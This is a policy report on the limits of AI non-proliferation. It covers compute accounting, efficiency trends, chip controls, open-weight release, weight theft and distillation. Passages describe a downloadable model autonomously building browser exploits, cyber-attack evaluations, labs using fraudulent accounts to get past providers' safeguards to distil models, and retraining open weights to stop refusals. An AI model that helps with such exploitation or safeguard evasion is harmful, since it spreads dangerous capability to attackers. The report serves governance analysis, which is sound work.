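# Why it would be hard to stop frontier AI capabilities from spreading: existing chips, chip production, smuggling and cloud access

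## What would it mean to stop an AI capability from spreading?

Non-proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping a dangerous technology from those who do not yet have it. In artificial intelligence (AI), it means keeping a specific ability, such as expert help with cyberattacks or pathogen design, from people, companies or governments that lack it. Such a policy could let translation software spread freely while limiting a system able to break into power grids to a few owners. Many proposals rely on controlling hardware, because the most capable models depend on very large numbers of specialised chips.

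Computer security has a recent example of a capability that did spread. When software makers publish a security fix, an attacker can study it to work out the flaw before every user has installed the fix. This used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to one of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone may download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each and without human input. The experimenters, from the research group Epoch AI, used an offline test environment and could not repeat the result on Chrome.

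*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world, from its performance, which is measured directly, for example by how well it predicts the next word of a text. Performance rises continuously, while capabilities can appear abruptly and are harder to predict. A government that restricts hardware to stop a capability from spreading may therefore not know in advance how much hardware that capability takes.

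### Chips, compute and models

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once, as AI models require. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, cost about $34,000 at release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a typical AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

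Compute is the computing power that such chips supply. Developers use it to train models and to run them. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it does its task well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. The weights fit in a computer file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without having trained it. Inference also takes a lot of hardware when there are many users. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving its users and developing new models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

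Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions. To add up chips of different makes, they convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chips' specifications, and performance in real use can differ. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that some 16 million were in operation.

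The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take about 73,000 H100s running for 100 days. This estimate assumes that the chips average 40% of their rated speed, since chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so at 40% one chip completes about 6.8×10^19 operations a day. At the H100's release price, the chips alone would cost about $2.5 billion. Developers don't disclose the compute used for many recent models, so the true record may well be higher. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

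### Terrorists, smaller states and great powers

How hard it would be for a government to deny others an AI capability depends on who they are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes non-proliferation only for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It recommends tracking chips, guarding model weights against theft and having AI companies build in safeguards against misuse. Between superpowers, it relies on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage the other's AI projects.

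A terrorist or criminal group cannot spend $2.5 billion on chips or secretly run an installation that draws more than 100 megawatts, so it could not train a model like Grok 4 even without chip controls. It can, however, download, steal or subscribe to a model that someone else has trained. Chip controls begin to matter for such groups only once the compute needed for a dangerous capability has fallen to an amount they could buy or rent.

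The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, doubts that denying access to AI capabilities is the right aim. She would rather use "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, to strengthen society's defences. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than non-proliferation. On chips, her position is closer to non-proliferation than the title suggests, since a control that only delays the spread of a capability would still lengthen the buffer.

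Some smaller states have the money and electricity for frontier training, but most make no advanced chips and so depend on sellers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Toner mentioned reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips, several times the number in the sum above. Companies defend such deals by arguing that China will make the sale if the United States refuses. Toner and the interviewer rejected this, arguing that China cannot make the chips. Production figures partly support them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025. China also has plenty of use for those chips at home. Keeping a capability from a state like this therefore depends largely on whether suppliers are willing to lose the business.

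A rival great power is by far the hardest case. China has its own chip designers, factories and AI companies, and it already has a large stock of chips. Bogaart and colleagues estimate China's share of the world's compute delivered since 2022 at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. Ten percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, more than 25 times the number needed in the Grok 4 calculation. No chip policy could now keep a capability on the scale of Grok 4 from the Chinese government, short of taking away installed chips. Restrictions on new chips could still limit how many large runs Chinese developers carry out at once, how many users they serve and how soon they reach the next level of capability.

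Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Toner told Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of these controls. This makes them hard to judge, because a rule that leaves China two years behind would succeed if the goal is delay but fail if the goal is that China never gets the capability.

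### Why proposals start with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI development, which skilled people combine. People can share data and algorithms at almost no cost and still keep them. For example, the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, worked with amounts of data and compute similar to those available before. Once they published the idea in 2017, any developer could use it. Talent is also hard to contain, because researchers change employers and countries and take their knowledge with them.

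A chip, by contrast, can only be in one place. A seller can refuse to ship it and an inspector can count it. Sastry and colleagues call these properties excludability and quantifiability, and they add that large-scale AI work is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that consume a great deal of power. The largest known AI data centre in mid-2026, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion, by Epoch AI's figures. Nobody could mistake it for a warehouse. (A site with a tenth of the chips, enough for the Grok 4 sum, would be much easier to overlook.)

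Supply is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies processors with data, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Ownership is nearly as concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to regulate frontier AI through its hardware could begin with about a dozen firms.

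None of this would help if good models did not need large numbers of chips. The evidence that they do is fairly strong for general-purpose systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. But the correlation describes how models compare with one another. It does not fix the compute needed for a given score, which has dropped from year to year. There are also exceptions that chip controls would miss entirely. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models, for military use for example, could be dangerous while needing little compute, and they would leave small-scale computing out of any control regime.

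Advocates often compare chips to uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking each shipment and verifying the disposal of old stock. But nuclear controls have been hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that enforcement has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that the controls were "at least somewhat enforceable" because a bomb depends on a physical bottleneck. Chips are a physical bottleneck too, but physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute behind an AI capability.

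### When would a regime hold?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that governments can be confident there are no secret AI projects if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. The share they must account for depends on the capability, because controls work only while the compute available outside them is less than the capability requires. If inspectors could account for 99% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, the missing 1% would be 160,000, enough to complete two training runs the size of Grok 4's within 100 days.

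Compute outside a regime's control can come from four sources. Owners may hide chips they already have. Factories outside the regime may keep making new ones. Smugglers may move chips out of the lawful trade, and an actor may rent time on chips that someone else lawfully owns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief on how states could check one another's claims about AI, mentions smuggling and renting data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions as ways around hardware-based checks.

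Adding the four sources together would count some chips twice. Smuggled chips and chips from secret factories become part of the hidden stock as soon as they arrive, so an estimate has to count each chip once, according to who can use it on a given date. Rented chips need separate treatment because they may be in a registered and inspected building and still be outside the regime's control if nobody checks what the tenant runs on them.

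The total also overstates what any one actor can do. If hundreds of owners in dozens of countries held the 160,000 missing chips, the owners could not combine them for a training run, because the chips in a run have to exchange data constantly. A criminal group can use only the chips it gathers itself, and that number is small. A large state could collect hidden chips in one place, and it could also take longer to train. Half as many chips can finish the same run in twice the time, so about 37,000 would be enough to train Grok 4 in 200 days.

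The compute needed for a capability falls over time as training methods improve, so an amount of leaked compute that is too small to matter one year may be enough a few years later. The amount needed also depends on how much the newcomer already knows. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A developer that has to find its own methods will need much more compute than the final training run uses, while one that can follow published methods may need little more than that.

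Anyone who downloads or steals a finished model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, not the 73,000 needed for training. An attack on Firefox could cost $1,000 because the developer of GLM 5.3 had already paid for the training. Pilz and colleagues call the spread that follows a public release of weights irreversible, because the developer cannot get the copies back.

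## How fast does the computing power behind a given capability shrink?

In 2017, training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues attribute declines of this kind to better chips, which do more arithmetic per dollar, and better training methods, which need less arithmetic to reach the same performance.

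### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends in a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in compute. Hardware price performance, written f_h, converts the money into a budget of b operations, so b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, written f_a, converts the budget into a model with performance p, so p = f_a(b). Together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time, so each year a fixed investment buys better performance (the performance effect) and a given level of performance takes a smaller investment (the access effect).

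Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a certain threshold. A large AI company, a smaller firm with a moderate budget and a private individual all want to develop such a model, but at first none of them can. After one round of improvements, the large company can reach the threshold. After a second, the smaller firm can too, and after a third, so can the individual, without spending more than at the start. By then the large company has models far above the threshold. The progress that spread Capability X has also kept the large company ahead, so it will probably be the first to reach the next dangerous capability too.

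The example assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that nobody uses a model that someone else trained. But the leaders' spending is rising fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Leaders also keep many of their methods secret. Both factors widen the gap between the large company and the rest, while copying finished models narrows it.

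### Measured rates of improvement

Under a regime that counts chips in H100-equivalents, only better training methods reduce the number that a training run needs. Better hardware makes compute cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but it doesn't change that number, because a faster chip counts as more H100-equivalents.

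The best-known older estimate is for image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. For language models, the usual figure has been a threefold reduction each year, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about ninefold a year among frontier models, with a range from 3 to 40. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is more relevant to proliferation. For each capability level,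 it tracks the later models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median decline across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold.

Ho reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, and he warns that the evidence is "pretty shoddy". Developers disclose so little about training compute that researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models, which can produce implausible rates. GPT-5, for example, came out a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 240-million-fold improvement if extrapolated to a full year. Ho's 2024 study also assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has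 shown that correcting this could make the rate up to nine times slower.

More fundamentally, the gains may depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models while removing well-known innovations one at a time. Most saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The transformers' advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10^16. Extrapolating to the much larger compute budgets of 2023, they attribute most of the progress since 2012 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

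If Gundlach and colleagues are right, controls on compute would be more effective than the simple model suggests. A developer with few chips gains less from inventions that help only at scale. It also has trouble finding new ones, since a method that works very well in a huge run may look unremarkable in a small test. The researchers think that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress as a whole. Past rates of progress may also not continue, because switching to transformers can't reduce the compute needed for a capability that developers first reached with transformers.

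Yet the compute needed for a given capability has kept falling since that switch. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, used 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Six and a half months earlier, Grok 4 had scored 147 with about 86 times as much compute. By the earlier Grok 4 calculation, the requirement fell from 73,000 H100s running for 100 days to about 850.

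That comparison overstates the drop, because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. GPT-5, from August 2025, is a fairer comparison. It scored 150 and, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. An elevenfold drop in under six months would still be much faster than threefold a year, though some of it may reflect what Moonshot learned from other companies' models.

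Better data is one likely explanation. Ho says developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, from which a model learns more per operation. He also notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from very small experiments. Threefold a year therefore looks like a cautious figure for a regime to plan with, and tenfold is plausible, at least for followers who can learn from others' work.

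### From 100,000 chips to a few hundred

The table starts with a capability that requires 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days when it first appears, somewhat more than Grok 4 needed. It shows how many H100-equivalents a newcomer would need for a run of the same length in later years.

| Years later | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
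| 1 | 50,000 | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 3,700 | 100 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 410 | 1 |

At the H100's release price, the original chips cost $3.4 billion. Five years later, the chips needed for the same capability would cost about $106 million at the twofold rate, $14 million at threefold and $34,000 at tenfold. Cheaper hardware would cut each figure by a further factor of nearly four. The roughly 400 chips needed at the threefold rate would draw around 400 kilowatts, so a building holding them would be far less conspicuous than a frontier data centre.

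The figures at the bottom of the tenfold column are probably too pessimistic, because no trend continues forever and very small models seem unable to hold everything that large ones can. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep the same broad abilities as the model it learned from. But a regime to stop capabilities from spreading would become hard to enforce well before the figure in that column fell to one.

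The same arithmetic shows how much time better enforcement adds. Suppose inspectors can keep any unauthorised group below 1,000 chips. Such a group can train the capability once the requirement falls to that level, which takes 6.6 years at the twofold rate, 4.2 years at threefold and 2 years at tenfold. Lowering the limit to 100 chips adds only 3.3, 2.1 or 1 years respectively. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same period, although it is presumably harder to achieve than the last.

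*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that a regime must either monitor a very large share of compute from the start or keep widening its coverage. It also warns that AI systems may take over much of the research into better training methods, which could make the compute needed for a given capability fall faster than it has so far.

### How far behind are the followers?

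Researchers can measure more directly how long a capability stays with the leaders by comparing the release dates of models that perform equally well. Most do this for open-weight models, the best of which are largely Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag behind the best closed models of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a longer lag of about eight months between the leading American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI's tests included two benchmarks with questions that developers could not have seen in advance, which may explain some of the difference.

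Hacking ability has received the closest attention. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. By October 2026, Epoch AI put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

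Headline benchmarks can make the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller than it is. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that it rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. A joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found a bigger difference when it tested models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control over the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts.

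We can test Pilz and colleagues' model against these lags. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and adds no more would need 25 months to match the leader's current model if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 12 months if it improves tenfold. If the follower's compute also grows threefold a year, these times drop to about 13 and 8 months.

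The model comes close to the measured lags only if progress continues at the higher rate and the follower keeps adding chips. Even then, it predicts a longer lag than most of those measured. Spending on compute is only a rough guide to the size of training runs, but the elevenfold difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 suggests that a tenfold gap is about right. Something the model leaves out must therefore be helping followers. Ho's best candidate is distillation, in which a developer trains its AI model on the outputs of a stronger one.

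### The non-proliferation window

Non-proliferation is feasible only before many actors can afford a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues call this window the critical period, and it is much the same as Toner's adaptation buffer. Like Toner, they would use it to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA before models can help amateurs design a pathogen. The length of the window depends on who is seeking the capability. For a well-funded Chinese company, it seems to be less than a year. A group that could get 400 chips and had to train its own model would wait about five years at the threefold rate, or about two and a half at the tenfold rate.

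Secrecy about methods could lengthen the delay before others can match a capability. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect that discoveries about methods will now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and rivals who make the same discoveries independently.

These routes can be fast. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, several other labs built their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seven months after its release. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with a new method and the others then work out what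 it did. So secrecy probably delays other labs by months rather than years. Ho reckons that even a lab with perfect knowledge of the method would still need about three months for the training run.

A leading lab could also reserve its most powerful systems for itself or for selected customers, which would deprive rivals of outputs to learn from and a working product to imitate. But this would cost the lab revenue, so a company seems unlikely to do it for long without government pressure.

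Restricting new chips would also delay followers. In the example of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, a complete freeze on its supply would lengthen the wait from 8 months to 12 if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, and from 13 months to 25 if it falls threefold. With fewer chips, followers could also run fewer experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that followers cannot reach the frontier just by copying.

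### Does reinforcement learning make capabilities more expensive?

Developers now produce reasoning models and models that act on their own in large part through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. This takes compute on top of the original training, and long reasoning increases the compute needed for each use of the finished model. If the most dangerous capabilities depend on both reinforcement learning and long reasoning, the compute they need might stop falling, or even rise.

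Most of the evidence so far suggests that reasoning models reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Ho and a colleague estimated that the shift to reasoning models improved scores on some tests as much as a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute would have. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that followed o1 within months, took 4×10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4×10^25 for o1.

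GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported Z.ai's statement that it reused the base model of GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that "every gain comes from post-training". (Post-training is everything after the first long phase of learning from text, including reinforcement learning.) A developer can evidently add a lot of hacking ability without training a new model from scratch. But companies publish very little about the compute they use in post-training, so the estimates of training compute above may leave some of it out. Followers also can't get all of these skills through distillation. They will probably need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires chips.

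The cost of long reasoning is easier to check. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These sums would not deter a criminal, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. The cost of running a model could still limit someone who wants to carry out a very large number of attacks at once.

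### Do defenders benefit from the leaders' head start?

Because large developers usually reach new capabilities first, defenders could use the best models before attackers have anything comparable. AISI describes this gap between closed and open models as preparation time. A company with early access to a frontier model can look for weaknesses in its own software and fix them before open-weight models can exploit them.

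This works only if someone notices the capability in time. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss a dangerous ability in testing and learn of it only after the public has access, when much of the window has passed. Repairs also take time to reach users, and the Firefox experiment showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit that delay.

A leader can also lose its advantage when a task has what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where further progress is worth little to the leader but followers can still catch up. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. If some form of attack has a similar ceiling, defenders will eventually face attackers whose models are as good as their own, though the defenders may still be able to run many more copies.

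In some fields, a better model may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of toxic agents that someone designs with a fairly good protein model. Even a much more capable model might not easily find a cure. For such a capability, the window is useful mainly for restricting the materials and equipment an attacker would need, or for keeping the capability itself from spreading.

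## Can a capability spread without anyone training it again?

A group with 400 chips would have to wait about five years for a capability if it had to train its own model, but it could instead copy a finished model if the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, takes more work than copying but needs only ordinary access to the stronger model. Controls on training hardware don't stop copying and only partly limit distillation.

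### Open release

Anyone who downloads a published model gets every capability the developer trained into it. They can also train it further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Pilz and colleagues contrast this with selling access through a product, where the developer keeps the weights and can continue to moderate their use. The developer can block a customer or add safeguards after launch. Once the weights are public, it can do neither, and it can't get the copies back.

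A regime therefore has to act before publication and bind every developer that has the capability, since one release is enough to spread it. That includes Chinese companies, whose open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers think that China is closing its capability gap with the United States by embracing open-weight models.

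### Theft and leaks

Stolen weights are as useful as published ones, but they reach only the thief and anyone the thief shares them with. A government that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the owner might never find out. If somebody posts the weights publicly, the effect is the same as an open release.

Meta's LLaMA language models spread through copying in 2023. In February, Meta announced the four models, which had 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Within weeks, a programmer had written software that ran the smaller models on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest model on 52,000 examples generated with one of OpenAI's models. The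 resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than the original, and the work cost less than $600. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, openly that July.

A current frontier model would be worth far more to a thief. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described a related case in a 2026 report. In January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google engineer on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. The engineer had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputing systems while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a start-up in China. Files like these would help a rival build a training system, but they wouldn't provide a finished model. Still, the case shows that a trusted employee can take a lot of secret material from one of the world's richest technology companies.

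### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a company sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It does not need the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers' terms of use forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing ones, and Anthropic does not sell access in China.

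In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* described much larger campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
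|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's safeguards to obtain its models' reasoning, and that DeepSeek's R1 model reasoned and phrased its answers in ways consistent with OpenAI's models. It also said that most of the distillation it had seen appeared to come from China, and occasionally some from Russia. Google reported that distillation attempts against its Gemini models had risen sharply and that not all of them were Chinese.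 One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts.

Three US security agencies went further in a joint advisory in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six firms and call distillation the "critical core" of the firms' model development. The agencies also consider DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek took from other models. However, some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but the original R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5's release that August, so DeepSeek could only have used GPT-5 for later versions.

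Chinese commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that distillation is common throughout the industry, but that does not answer the main complaint, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of use.

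The followers' gains are harder to establish than the number of exchanges they collected. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic gives no figures for these gains, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

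Kimi K3's test results suggest that there are limits to how much capability a developer can gain by extracting data from another model. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Yet Kimi K3 did far worse than the strongest models in the British and American tests on browser flaws, so the extracted data did not bring it level with the frontier in that skill.

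Distillation is cheap compared with frontier training. At a full price of five cents per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.6 million. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Chinese users often pay 70% to 90% less than full price through unofficial resellers.

Training on the answers doesn't take much compute either. If each exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges contain about 300 billion tokens. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, and training takes roughly six operations for each of those weights. One pass through all the answers would take about 6×10^22 FLOP, which 85 H100s could do in ten days. That is 1% of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5's whole training.

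Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. The calculation supports this only in part. A distiller needs a capable model to start from and large-scale reinforcement learning to get the most out of it. Both take far more chips than the distillation itself. But a company that can't train its own starting model can download an open-weight one, much as the Stanford team built on LLaMA.

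### Can the sellers of access prevent distillation?

A seller that discovers distillation can't take back the answers by closing the accounts, so its best chance is to make the valuable ones hard to get. Anthropic reports that before the release of GLM-5.3, the model in the Firefox experiment, Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Its researchers then turned to an older Claude model and to the best model of another American laboratory, because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. Safeguards on one model can therefore simply divert distillation to less protected models.

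Withholding a model altogether seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. US export controls blocked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from mid-June 2026, as Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, and the government lifted them about two weeks later. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they kept practically everyone from using the models.

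Uren expects the large grey market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban, because it makes so much money. The resellers' customers include students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies. Some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such records. A developer can therefore obtain training data without querying the model it is copying.

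Some access is also legal. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google serve Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), an article by the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網. US rules at the time restricted direct access to a few of the newest models but did not bar companies headquartered in China from buying advanced AI services elsewhere. Nothing suggests that these subsidiaries were distilling the models, but they had the access that distillation requires.

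The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the government to treat distillation through fraudulent accounts as industrial espionage. It asks Congress to have officials refer suitable cases to the Justice Department and consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The committee concedes that existing law does not clearly cover all the conduct it calls stealing. Uren recounts that in mid-June 2026 the administration was preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

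### How much hardware does a copy need?

To run a model at a useful speed, its chips have to hold all the weights in memory. Developers often store each weight, or parameter, as a 16-bit number, but they can round it to four bits with a fairly small loss of quality. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which at four bits each take up about 500 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640, enough to hold the whole model and leave about 140 gigabytes for the text it is processing.

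At the H100's release price, the eight chips cost about $272,000. They draw around 8 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Even a model with three trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would fit on three of these eight-chip servers.

Copied models are a serious problem for a regime that looks for training runs. Training Kimi K2.5 on eight H100s would take about 29 years, so inspectors concerned only with training could safely ignore a cluster of that size. But the same eight chips can run a downloaded or stolen copy on the day it arrives. One proposed treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, which is enough for two eight-chip servers.

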